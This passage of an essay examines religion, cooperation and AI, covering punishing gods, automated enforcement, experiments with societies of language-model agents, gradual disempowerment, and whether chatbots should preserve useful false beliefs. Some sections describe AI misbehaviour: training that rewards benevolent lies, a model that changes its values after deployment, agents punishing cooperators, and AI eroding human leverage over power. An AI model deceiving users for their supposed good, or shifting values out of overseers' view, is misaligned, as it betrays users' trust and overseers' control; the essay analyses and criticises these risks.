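Historical religions offer a different kind of evidence. Poulsen and DeDeo, in *Cognitive Attractors and the Cultural Evolution of Religion*, analysed 407 religious groups using 20 yes-or-no traits, such as whether a god watches people and whether it punishes them. Twenty traits allow about a million combinations, far more than the number of known religions, so they fitted a model that estimates how likely each combination is:

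P(combination) ∝ exp(Σ *h*ᵢσᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ).

Here σᵢ is +1 if the religion has trait *i* and −1 if it doesn't, *h*ᵢ adjusts for how common the trait is, and *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if traits *i* and *j* tend to go together. Watching and punishing go together strongly. In the model, only about 16% of punishing gods fail to watch. Poulsen and DeDeo found that state support changed this pattern most. Among state-supported religions, the share rises to about 23%. Their example is Ugarit, an ancient city in Syria, where the community watched for offences and people brought them before a god for judgement, much as they would bring a case before an official.

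Poulsen and DeDeo take this as support for Norenzayan's view that courts and police can take over from watchful gods. It supports only part of that view. In the model, punishing gods are no rarer where the state backs the religion, so the state seems to replace the god's monitoring but not its punishments. "State support" also means official backing for the religion, not effective policing, so a modern secular state that backs no religion would count as lacking it.

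### What automated enforcement can do

AI could make monitoring much cheaper. An auditor has time to check only a small sample of a firm's invoices, but a language model can read all of them. Card companies already use software to block suspicious payments within seconds, and tax offices use it to choose which returns to examine.

Automated watching also produces false accusations, which believers assume an all-knowing god never makes. In the ten-person coin game, giving costs 8 coins. Suppose a monitor catches a free rider with probability *p*, wrongly accuses a giver with probability *f*, and fines either of them *s* coins. Giving then pays only if

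(*p* − *f*) × *s* > 8.

With a fine of 10 coins, a monitor that catches 90% of free riders and wrongly accuses 5% of givers is accurate enough to deter cheating, because free riders pay on average 8.5 coins more in fines than givers do. If it wrongly accuses 15% of givers, that difference falls to 7.5 coins and people do better by cheating, even though the monitor catches as many free riders as before. A larger fine would restore the incentive to give, but more innocent people would pay it.

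Software can sometimes remove the need for punishment. Suppose each of the ten players hands 10 coins to a program, which puts them in the pot only if everyone has paid and otherwise returns them. A player who holds out now ends with 10 coins, and one who pays ends with 20 if the others also pay, so nobody can benefit from the pot without contributing. But among a thousand players, one stubborn person could block the scheme. The program can also hold only things like money, not the effort someone puts into looking after a sick neighbour.

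AI mediation has also advanced. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing a language model that read the opinions of small groups in Britain and drafted statements the members could agree on. Members preferred its drafts to those of human mediators somewhat more often than not, and they tended to be less divided afterwards. A village elder does similar work, but usually also has the standing to hold people to an agreement.

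Enforcement can weaken the motives it is meant to support. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had several Israeli day-care centres start fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they were paying for rather than an imposition on the staff. They kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. Penalties don't always have this effect, since people who had played under a generous leader went on giving when nobody could punish them. If the theory of silly rules is right, automated enforcement has another drawback, because people who never see their neighbours object to a broken rule can't learn whether those neighbours would defend an important one.

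### Societies made of language-model agents

If AI agents trade and negotiate for people, they will have to cooperate with one another, and researchers have begun to test whether the institutions that have long helped humans cooperate also work for AI agents. *CoopEval* (2026), for instance, compares mechanisms such as reputation, in which agents meet new partners each round and can see how those partners behaved before.

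*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which twelve agents running the same model decided over twelve rounds how much to give each other. Each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence. After each game, the more successful half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice, so the strategies could evolve. When agents could spend resources to punish each other, those running Claude did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher. Those running Gemini punished too much and lost resources.

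Punishment often fails among smaller models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open models through 9,115 simulations. In one game, much like the one with the common pot, four agents each received 20 points in each of ten rounds, and every point put in the pot returned 0.4 points to each of them. In some runs, agents could also punish another agent by spending 1 point to take away 3 of that agent's points. Punishment raised contributions in the human experiment used as the benchmark, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by as much as half of an agent's endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment.

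*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests a reason. In its game, agents that contributed more tended to be punished more, although the 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors. If givers are fined more often than free riders, *f* exceeds *p* in the inequality above, and the fines reward cheating. In another experiment from *In Search of Machine Normativity*, researchers told agents to be bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all of the agents cheated and punished anyone who punished cheating, apparently because they saw that punishment as disruptive.

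AI agents can also fail to cooperate well for reasons unrelated to punishment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) had agents harvest a shared resource, propose norms and vote on them. When the resource was plentiful, some societies of agents told to be altruistic took too little and starved. Reasoning ability doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since models such as OpenAI's o1 gave far less to a common pot than some simpler models did.

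Agents are better at coordinating. In another of Bin Tareaf's tests, 24 agents met in random pairs and had to settle on one of ten names. Agents from ten of the twelve models usually did, largely because copies of a model start out preferring the same names. These conventions were often hard to change. In human experiments, a committed minority of 21% to 25% can overturn a convention. Of the nine models with results, two switched when 20% of the agents held out for another name, five needed 30% or 40%, and two did not reliably switch even at 40%. A norm among identical agents could therefore be closer to lock-in than the same norm among people.

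All of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Bin Tareaf ran his models on a single consumer graphics card. Swapping the order of two options cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, so a result from one set of agents may not apply to another. But the experiments do show that a society of AI agents can have penalties, votes and reputations and still fail to cooperate.

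### When power no longer needs people

Better agents might overcome those failures, but their success could create another problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served people as well as they have partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems could not run without people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a ruler who treats people too badly loses revenue or an army. Similarly, firms need workers, and an idea can spread only if people are willing to repeat it.

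In the coin game, ten givers put in 100 coins, which double to 200, and the paid leader lives on about 14 of them. If the givers refuse to pay, the leader gets nothing. But if machines put in the 100 coins, the leader can keep all 200, and a strike by the ten people changes nothing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes or consent. AI could also make governments less dependent on people for tax collection, policing and the law. Nobody has to plan this, because replacing each person with a cheaper machine can look sensible at the time.

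Human cooperation would then matter less for producing things and more for keeping those who control the machines accountable. Holding them accountable is also a common-pot problem, because a person who protests, testifies against an official or refuses an unlawful order takes a personal risk, while everyone shares the benefit.

Such cooperation can require a place to gather that the ruling party does not run. In Leipzig in 1989, St Nicholas Church provided one. Demonstrations against the East German government grew out of Monday prayers there, and on 9 October about 70,000 people marched. Most of them probably weren't believers, since East Germany was already one of the least religious countries in the world. The security forces had prepared for violence but held back. A government with automated police would not have depended on officers being willing to fire.

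On this view, we would have to reassess the value of each older belief. Reverence for rank would become more dangerous, because it discourages people from challenging whoever is in charge. Religion could help or hurt, since churches have sheltered dissidents and blessed kings. The games with coins and dice measured only whether a belief makes people honest about small sums, which might matter less than whether it makes them willing to take risks for strangers.

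The argument has weak points. Norway has relied partly on oil revenue for half a century and is still one of the best-governed countries. It had honest officials and a strong democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work or fight. But pensioners vote, and their votes count partly because the officials and soldiers who carry out the result are people who expect to grow old too.

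Another objection is that people could use one system to restrain another, for example by electing a government that regulates companies run by AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and culture can also influence government. Companies that no longer need workers would still have money to spend on politics, and AI-made culture could persuade voters that nothing is wrong. AI could also help citizens check the government, for example by reading all its invoices, but only if they can get the invoices and make someone act on what the AI finds.

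### A new top rank

In November 2026 AI companies argued in public about whether AI should ever hold authority over people. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view cite driverless cars, arguing that once a machine is demonstrably safer, keeping a person in charge leads to more deaths. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke against a handover.

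Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), in Newsweek, reported that he distinguished AI that governs a society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes even where it would be more efficient without them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reported that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

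The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but some jobs involve both. Software that picks which benefit claims to investigate completes a task for the agency that bought it, but it also has an official's power over a claimant whose payments stop. The comparison with human leaders suggests asking whether people can overrule and replace the system, as the villagers of Törbel could replace the official who fined them. Doing so takes understanding as well as legal power. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics. People could then keep their formal rights to dismiss an AI without knowing when to use them.

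Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, also invoked religion in the dispute, citing the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Someone who believes this has a reason to refuse rule by AI however well the AI performs. Amodei's appeal to legitimacy gives people without a religion a similar reason. People who judge rulers only by results would have neither reason to refuse once an AI's results were better than those of human rulers.

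## Should an AI system preserve a useful belief that it takes to be false?

Suppose the boy who stole from his employer asks a chatbot whether God really saw him, as his grandmother said. Suppose also that the chatbot assigns this claim a low probability, but that fear of God keeps people in his town from stealing. He may steal again if the chatbot reports this estimate, but it would mislead him by saying that God saw him. The developer of a popular chatbot makes this choice for hundreds of millions of people, rather than for one family as a grandmother does.

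The dilemma arises only if people must hold the belief sincerely for it to work. In the coin game, a player who expects a god to take 9 coins from a free rider will give, because giving costs only 8. A player who thinks the god is a story expects no penalty for free riding.

### Lies for the public good

In Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates compares falsehood to a medicine that only physicians should handle. Rulers may lie to enemies or citizens for the public good, but a private person who lies to the rulers commits a worse fault than a patient who lies to a doctor. In the most famous of the falsehoods he proposes, the noble lie, citizens would be told that they were all born from the same earth, and that a god had mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into farmers and craftsmen. Socrates hopes that even the rulers will believe this story, which would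 make citizens loyal to each other and content with their rank.

Plato's treatment of divine punishment shows how hard such editing is. Socrates wants poets to stop describing the underworld as terrible, because soldiers who fear it will not risk death. He concedes that the frightening stories may have "a use of some kind", and the Republic ends with a tale in which the dead pay tenfold for their crimes. The same fear might therefore deter theft and also make soldiers less brave. A ruler who edited the stories would need to know the size of each effect, and nobody knows that for any living religion. Even in the die game, the link between fear of a god and fairness to strangers was small and only a correlation.

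In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked when utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness they produce, may break a rule they want others to keep. He concluded that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Sidgwick added that people should keep the doctrine fairly secret, since most people are already too inclined to hide their wrongdoing.

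He thought such cases were rare, partly because people's dislike of lying would fade once everyone accepted lying as legitimate. A society can't let anyone lie and count on that dislike to keep lying rare, though it can let anyone stay celibate because most people will still want to marry. A secret exception is therefore safe only if few people make it and few find out.

A chatbot fails both conditions, because the same policy applies in every conversation and outsiders constantly test the models. If 300 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of exposing a deliberate lie about God, the chance that it stays hidden is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the lie were exposed, users would have reason to doubt whatever else the chatbot had told them for their own good.

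In the 1980s the philosopher Bernard Williams attacked Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected to an elite that manages people by a theory it hides from them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences must accept that secrecy is sometimes right. They may be right, but an AI company would still have to show that its own lie is one of the rare justified ones, and it couldn't do so publicly without revealing the lie.

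### Could the policy survive being public?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that people should choose principles of justice on the understanding that everyone will know them. He wrote in a footnote that this requirement rules out Plato's noble lie, as well as unbelievers promoting religion to prop up a social system that could not otherwise survive.

Rawls's publicity condition allows some secrets. Drivers can know that some police cars are unmarked, and knowing this makes them slow down everywhere. But a company could not publish the rule "our chatbot says that God punishes theft because the belief is useful" and expect the chatbot's warnings to frighten anyone who had read it. Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a society, so his condition does not automatically cover a single answer about hell, but it is harder to exempt a policy that shapes what much of the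 population hears about religion.

The philosopher Richard Joyce suggested moral fictionalism as a way to keep useful language without deceiving anyone. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), he argued that moral claims are false, because nothing has the kind of authority over us that they assume, but that people might do well to go on using them as a fiction. Joyce compares this to someone who wants to exercise regularly and thinks "I must do fifty sit-ups", while knowing that slightly fewer would do. The "must" stops the person from making excuses, though on reflection they would admit that it isn't literally true.

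This could work for a habit that people already want to keep, and it could preserve festivals or the wording of an oath after people stop believing. Fear of divine punishment would be harder to preserve, because someone who could gain 8 coins by cheating has a motive to remember that the god is fictional. A horror film can frighten people who know that it is fiction, but few of them would give up 8 coins because of that fear.

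A 2011 experiment with children supports the same conclusion. Jared Piazza and colleagues told some five- to nine-year-olds that an invisible "Princess Alice" was in the room, then left them with a game at which they could easily cheat. Children who said they believed in her tended to cheat less than children left alone without the story. But the study was small, and children who believe what adults tell them may also be more obedient.

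### The case against benevolent deception

Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge AI by results rather than by users' approval, but they recognize that this could encourage lying, a problem they call the paternalism loophole. Patients who overrate a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, and runners who overrate themselves may train harder. An AI system graded only on outcomes would therefore learn to exaggerate, a benevolent deception that improves results in the way that flattery wins approval.

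Developers could subtract points for lies, but a large enough benefit would outweigh any fixed penalty. Suppose they score an answer by the total coins that ten players end up with, minus 50 if the answer is a lie. If a lie convinces the players that a punishing god exists, all ten give and finish with 200 coins, whereas without that belief they keep their coins and finish with 100. The lie scores 150 and the truth scores 100, so training rewards the lie.

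Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a constraint, so the system rejects a lie however much good it would do. Like an honest doctor, the system can still choose what to emphasize and when to say it. A chatbot talking to the boy could first discuss the employer he robbed and how to return the money, then turn to his question about God. It could not keep changing the subject to preserve his fear, because Kazeev and Phan also count strategic omission as deception.

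The honesty rule applies to what the system itself asserts. Kazeev and Phan would let it draft a persuasive sales pitch but not a fake testimonial, so it could presumably help a priest write a sermon on hell. They also distinguish laws that require silence from laws that require false statements. If a government banned chatbots from denying God's existence, a developer could comply and disclose the restriction. If the government ordered chatbots to affirm a claim that their models represented as false, the developer would have to break the honesty rule or leave the country's market.

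Their honesty test has a gap, however, because it compares a model's statements only with the probabilities the model itself assigns. A developer who wanted to preserve fear of God could train a model to assign divine punishment a high probability. The model would then pass the test while spreading its developer's deception, much as Plato's rulers would sincerely repeat the noble lie. The separate rule on factual accuracy would catch a false claim about vaccines, but not one about divine punishment, because no benchmark can establish whether a god punishes theft.

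A follower of Sidgwick could object that an absolute rule forbids even a lie that would save a society, and this is a real drawback. But to recognize such a case, an AI system would need to know that cooperation depended on the belief, that no court or custom could replace the belief in time, and that the lie would stay hidden. The evidence from history and experiments does not support that much confidence about any religious belief. A system trained to look for exceptions would also mistake some ordinary cases for exceptions.

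### What companies tell their models to do

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer factual questions from the best evidence and, on most moral questions, to give context without taking a side. "Does God punish thieves?" is not clearly either kind of question. Models should present less mainstream religious traditions with respect and proper context. A model may explain that a practice has no factual support, but it should not condemn it wholesale or try to talk the user out of it.

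The same rules count against protecting a belief by deception. By default, models may not tell white lies or deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user understands to be true. They also may not steer users through selective emphasis. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. A model that follows these rules may not decide for itself that a town should keep believing in hell because the fear is useful.

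OpenAI illustrates how a model should describe a traditional institution with sample answers to a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why many communities trust the jirga and why some of its rulings have drawn criticism. The rejected answer says that modern courts should probably replace it.

These are defaults, and a business building on the model can explicitly override the honesty default. It could build a chatbot that preaches hell as a certainty, although OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes a later revision of the document.

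Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the standing instructions the company gave that model in its chat app in September 2026. The rules on evenhandedness don't name religion, but they cover ethical and empirical positions in general. When a user asks Claude to argue for a position, it should give the best case the position's defenders would make, present it as theirs, and finish with opposing views. It may decline to give a one-word answer to a contested question. So a believer who asked for the case that God punishes thieves would also get the objections, and the boy who wanted a yes or no might not get one.

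The prompt also tells Claude not to reinforce false beliefs in users who seem to be losing touch with reality, but it says reasonable disagreement is not a sign of this. Someone who says God spoke to them last night could be describing an ordinary religious experience or the start of an illness.

### Between a lie and a denial

A chatbot can explain what a tradition teaches without asserting that the teaching is true. "What does Islam teach about theft?" has a correct answer whether or not God exists. Such answers serve believers well, as long as the chatbot reports disagreements within the faith and doesn't present Muslim beliefs as fact. But they preserve belief mainly among people who already ask such questions.

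An AI system can also say that the question is contested, which may be enough to weaken people's fear of supernatural punishment. In the coin game, cheating saves a player 8 coins. A player who is 95% sure of a god who takes 9 coins from every free rider expects to lose 8.55 coins by cheating, so giving is the better choice. If a balanced answer lowers that confidence to 80%, the expected loss falls to 7.2 coins, and cheating becomes the better choice. But if the god takes 100 coins, even a player who is only 10% sure still has reason to give. People don't calculate this precisely, but fear of hell could survive a balanced answer that ends the fear of a milder spirit. Such an answer can also mislead. If a model assigns a 99% probability to a claim being false, a balanced answer suggests more doubt than that, and Kazeev and Phan count distorted confidence as dishonest.

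The chatbot can also explain what a practice does without endorsing the doctrine behind it. Whether this weakens the practice should depend on who benefits. A cook who learns that wood ash prevents pellagra has a better reason to keep adding it. A Balinese farmer who learns that joint planting starves pests has a reason to follow the temple's calendar, at least when pests are bad. But a player who learns that fear of God makes people share still saves 8 coins by cheating, and benefits from that fear only if other people keep it.

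There is little direct evidence on this. The psychologists Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley reported in 2005 that people valued beliefs, including religious ones, less after listing things that could explain them than after listing things the beliefs could explain. This suggests that explaining why people believe in God could make the belief seem less important to them, though that is very different from giving it up.

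Evidence from medicine is more hopeful. In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave patients with irritable bowel syndrome pills that they openly described as placebos. About 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of patients who got no pills. Knowing that the pills were placebos did not eliminate the benefit, although the researchers had also told patients that placebos can work, and the patients rated their own symptoms. The comparison with religious belief is also limited because the patients wanted the pills to help them, while someone tempted to steal does not want the fear of God to stop them.

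### Those who reject the premise

Many people would object that the belief isn't false. For the grandmother, God's knowledge of the theft is a fact, and its usefulness is irrelevant. Philosophers disagree about whether God exists. In a 2020 survey of mostly English-speaking philosophers, about 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% theism, but in an earlier survey most specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists. That may be because specialists know the arguments best, or because believers are more likely to choose the subject. Even among theists, many don't believe in hell. Some philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein deny that "God sees you" is a factual hypothesis at all. If they are right, a model can't sensibly assign it a probability.

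Explaining a belief's function does not refute it either. Fear of snakes probably helped our ancestors survive, and snakes exist.

A model's low estimate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its answers about religion depend partly on which texts its developers chose, as Talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, showed. So "people disagree, and here is why" may be the most accurate answer to whether God exists, as well as the most tactful. A narrower claim can be easier to check. If a family says that a spirit caused a child's fever and a blood test finds malaria, the chatbot should say that the parasite caused the fever and that the child needs treatment. The family may reply that the spirit sent the mosquito, and no blood test can rule that out.

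## How should values be specified for a whole civilization?

A chatbot that wrongly blames a spirit for a child's fever harms one family. But if most AI systems follow the same specification (a written or trained account of what to value), a mistake in it reaches everyone at about the same time, and no unaffected society is left for others to copy.

Suppose that a change in values has a 5% chance of badly damaging cooperation. If ten societies each make a different change, the chance that at least one is damaged is about 40%. If all ten make the same change and it works the same way everywhere, there is a 5% chance that all ten are damaged. The expected number of damaged societies is 0.5 in both cases, but a society that fails alone can recover by copying its neighbours.

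Comparison also helps people find the cause of a decline. Researchers could attribute part of the fall in American churchgoing to Sunday shopping only because some states had kept their shops closed. If trust fell in every country after a worldwide change in what chatbots taught, it would be hard to tell whether the chatbots or something else, such as a recession, had caused it. Several companies write their own specifications today, but their models already resemble each other more than people do.

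The hardest values to specify are those that are useful but rest on a false premise. For example, a market trader named Ruth might keep her promises because she believes that God is watching. This example assumes, for the sake of argument, that no god is watching and that her town depends on people like her keeping their word.

### What would Ruth want if she knew more?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. A helper who knows this and wants Fred to get what he is after should not simply hand him box A.

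If Ruth keeps her promises only to escape punishment, keeping them is like choosing box A. Once she knew that nobody was watching, she would want to break them whenever it paid. But she may be more like Fred, another of Yudkowsky's examples. Fred hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody, and the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow even after he learns that such beings are a myth. Ruth may likewise have come to care about being someone others can rely on, in which case she would still want to keep her promises after learning that nobody was watching. Which is true depends on facts about her mind that Ruth may not know.

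Even a selfish Ruth might have little influence, because the AI combines everyone's wishes. In the coin game, each of the ten players would like to keep their own coins while the other nine give, but those nine oppose that wish. All ten would rather everyone gave than nobody did. Yudkowsky expects shared wishes to add up and opposed ones to cancel out, so his AI should try to keep people cooperating, perhaps by setting up a better court.

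The AI could also leave Ruth's belief alone. It only predicts what Ruth would want if she were well informed, and that informed Ruth might prefer that nobody tell the real one. Yudkowsky hopes that people will be able to understand the rules such an AI sets for their world, but guesses that they would be worse off if it argued with them or showed them its reasoning. If the AI also had to be honest, it could stay silent only until Ruth asked.

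Ruth might object that what she would want without her faith has nothing to do with what she wants. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by having the AI count only the wishes that people want it to count. He also defines "distance" as how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the actual person. The distance is short if Ruth would readily agree, medium if she would first need long education and argument, and long if she could not understand the wish at all. The greater the distance, the less the AI should act on a wish to do something specific, though it should still listen to a distant warning. He also suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

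Under those rules, the AI would be slow to remove Ruth's belief while many believers firmly objected. But Yudkowsky had doubts about the rules before he finished the essay. A system that needs so much agreement might never correct its programmers' first mistakes.

People's informed wishes may also fail to converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should stop safely. He also concedes that a selfish 80% might vote to exclude the other 20%. One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", who sees the predicted result and can only approve it or stop the AI, but this judge could easily reject a good result. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled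 from the interracial marriages of 2000.

A more practical limitation of the proposal is that nobody can build such an AI. It would have to know what Ruth's belief does for her town, which evidence from history and experiments leaves uncertain. A developer who tries today to work out what believers would want if they knew more will mostly end up with the developer's own opinions. Yudkowsky himself warns against acting on such guesses about a friend unless the friend would readily agree.

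### A parliament that rarely acts

Suppose you find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true (one species is), but you have lost your reason for holding it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) considers what would happen if AI systems applied this reasoning to human values. If people hold certain values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, they would hold them whether or not the values were correct. The same reasoning applies to belief in a watchful god, if that belief spread because it helped groups cooperate.

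An argument of this kind can undermine Ruth's reasons for her belief, but it doesn't affect whether the belief is useful. An AI that dropped every value it could debunk would drop hers. Dale and Saad worry that a system could behave well throughout training and then change its values when it encountered such an argument after deployment. They think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much. A safe AI could become dangerous by handling these arguments badly, though handling them correctly would not fix an AI that was already dangerous.

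One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks. One member might be a utilitarian, another might think that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and a third might defend common sense. The parliament could act only with broad agreement. In an imagined test, three such models receive invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The models then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one votes no.

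The utilitarian might want Ruth to keep her belief because it works, while the second member might object to leaving her deceived. If they didn't agree, the parliament would do nothing and she would keep her belief.

This gives more protection when the members differ more. Suppose each of three members wrongly approves a harmful change 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three approve it only 0.8% of the time. If they are near copies of one model and always err together, all three approve it 20% of the time. Requiring all three to agree also blocks some good changes. If each member independently approves a good change 80% of the time, all three approve it only about half the time.

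Dale and Saad admit that the approach suits only cases in which waiting is safe, unlike driving on a highway. Advice about religion may be another exception. A chatbot still has to answer Ruth while its parliament is deadlocked, and if its usual answers leave God out, they may already be weakening her belief. A rule against hasty change protects her only if someone has decided which answers count as leaving things unchanged.

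### Leaving it to each community

Yudkowsky's proposal works best if people would come to agree under ideal conditions. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that they would. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind but not writing on its behalf, treat moral disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together anyway. They compare society to a quilt, an image they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities with different norms, and the stitches are institutions such as courts and legislatures, which let people settle disputes without sharing values.

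Part of their case is that people may punish someone for breaking a pointless, or "silly," rule just as they would for breaking an important one, so members of a society can't easily tell which of their rules cooperation needs. Leibo and colleagues add that if foragers often can't explain why their survival techniques work, people in complex modern societies surely can't explain all their norms.

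They therefore want communities to shape the AI systems they use. Those systems would have more information about their surroundings and keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them. A chatbot in Ruth's town might talk about promises as her congregation does, while one across the border might treat a promise as a contract. If cheating then rose in one town, people there could look at what the other town was doing. Of all the proposals, this one best preserves that kind of comparison, which a single specification would remove.

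This approach has trouble with facts. Leibo and colleagues largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion because communities differ on what counts as good evidence. They do accept that better information can settle some disagreements, and they need that exception because the malaria parasite, for example, kills children regardless of what their village believes about fevers.

Someone also has to speak for the community. If the elders of Ruth's congregation set the chatbot's norms, then her daughter, who has stopped believing, may get the elders' answers to her private questions. The chatbot would also need personal information about its users to fit their circumstances, so the researchers call for strong privacy protection. A village that accuses people of witchcraft could ask for a chatbot that helps it do so. Leibo and colleagues would keep basic safety limits on every system,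 so some central authority must still decide what no community may have. Kazeev and Phan's floor is one attempt to answer that question.

### Recording why people hold a value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers record values badly. A ranking of preferences can show that someone would rather keep a promise than break it, but it leaves out their reasons. A written constitution can include reasons, but ordinary text has no set rules for what counts as a value or how one value supports another. The paper proposes "thick" models of value, which are structured records of what people care about and why. Such a record could show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible.

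Suppose Ruth's record lists two reasons for keeping promises, that God is watching and that her customers rely on her. If she stops believing the first, the second may be enough for her to keep them. If the record lists only the first, a developer can see in advance that she may stop keeping promises if she loses that belief. The developer could not see this from a ranking of her preferences or a count of her broken promises.

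Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. Ruth would probably endorse losing her faith after years of reading and argument, but she might not if it faded because her chatbot never mentioned God.

Causal opacity limits all this, because people often don't know what their customs and values do. The cooks who add wood ash to maize say that it is their custom, so a record of their reasons would not show that the ash prevents pellagra. Ruth may not know that her fear of God reassures lenders in the next town. Developers would have to measure what a value does and record that separately, which is much harder than interviewing people. The researchers describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

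The "full stack" in their title includes institutions as well as AI, because a system can serve its operator perfectly and still harm people if the operator has the wrong goal. For example, a company may translate a user's wish for friendship into time spent on its platform, and then into quarterly revenue. Likewise, if a court and the fear of God deter cheats in Ruth's town only in combination, an AI that removed the fear would have to come with a stronger court to keep people from cheating.

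### What believers and unbelievers could both sign

Social-contract theories ask which rules people would agree to live under. Kazeev and Phan describe a proposal of this kind by Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, in which everyone affected by an AI system would negotiate the standards it follows. The ten players in the coin game could easily agree to punish free riders, since all of them gain, without having to agree about God. Ruth could sign because she believes God commands honesty, and her neighbour because he wants reliable suppliers. John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

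The contract would keep the useful conduct and leave out the disputed belief, which Ruth could still hold privately. But the signatories would also have to pay for a court to punish people who break their promises, and they could protect only the functions they knew about. Negotiators in Bali in 1970, for example, might have promised to respect the goddess and still have dropped her planting dates. Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values could negotiate bad standards.

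The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life signed with Microsoft, IBM and others in 2020, resembles such a contract. Its principles include transparency, inclusion and impartiality, and none mentions God. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions did so in Hiroshima in 2024. The secular wording made it possible for all of them to sign, but it also means the document does nothing to preserve Ruth's belief.

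Religious bodies have stated their own views on AI. In *Antiqua et nova* (2025), two Vatican departments insisted that people must remain responsible for decisions made with AI, and warned that treating an AI as a substitute for God would be idolatry. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles denying that technology should ever take over the dominion that God entrusted to humanity. Neither document defends faith as a useful way to make traders honest. Both bodies would reject the assumption that Ruth is mistaken, so classing her belief as a helpful error in a specification would mean taking a side against them.

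### Too much change or too little

The economist Robin Hanson worries that values already change too freely. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultural evolution works only if there are enough different cultures and if selection removes harmful changes faster than new ones pile up. He writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change and often faced war. Most have since merged into national cultures, and elites everywhere now share much the same outlook. Cultures seldom die out now, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and expects it to lead societies to adopt values that serve them badly.

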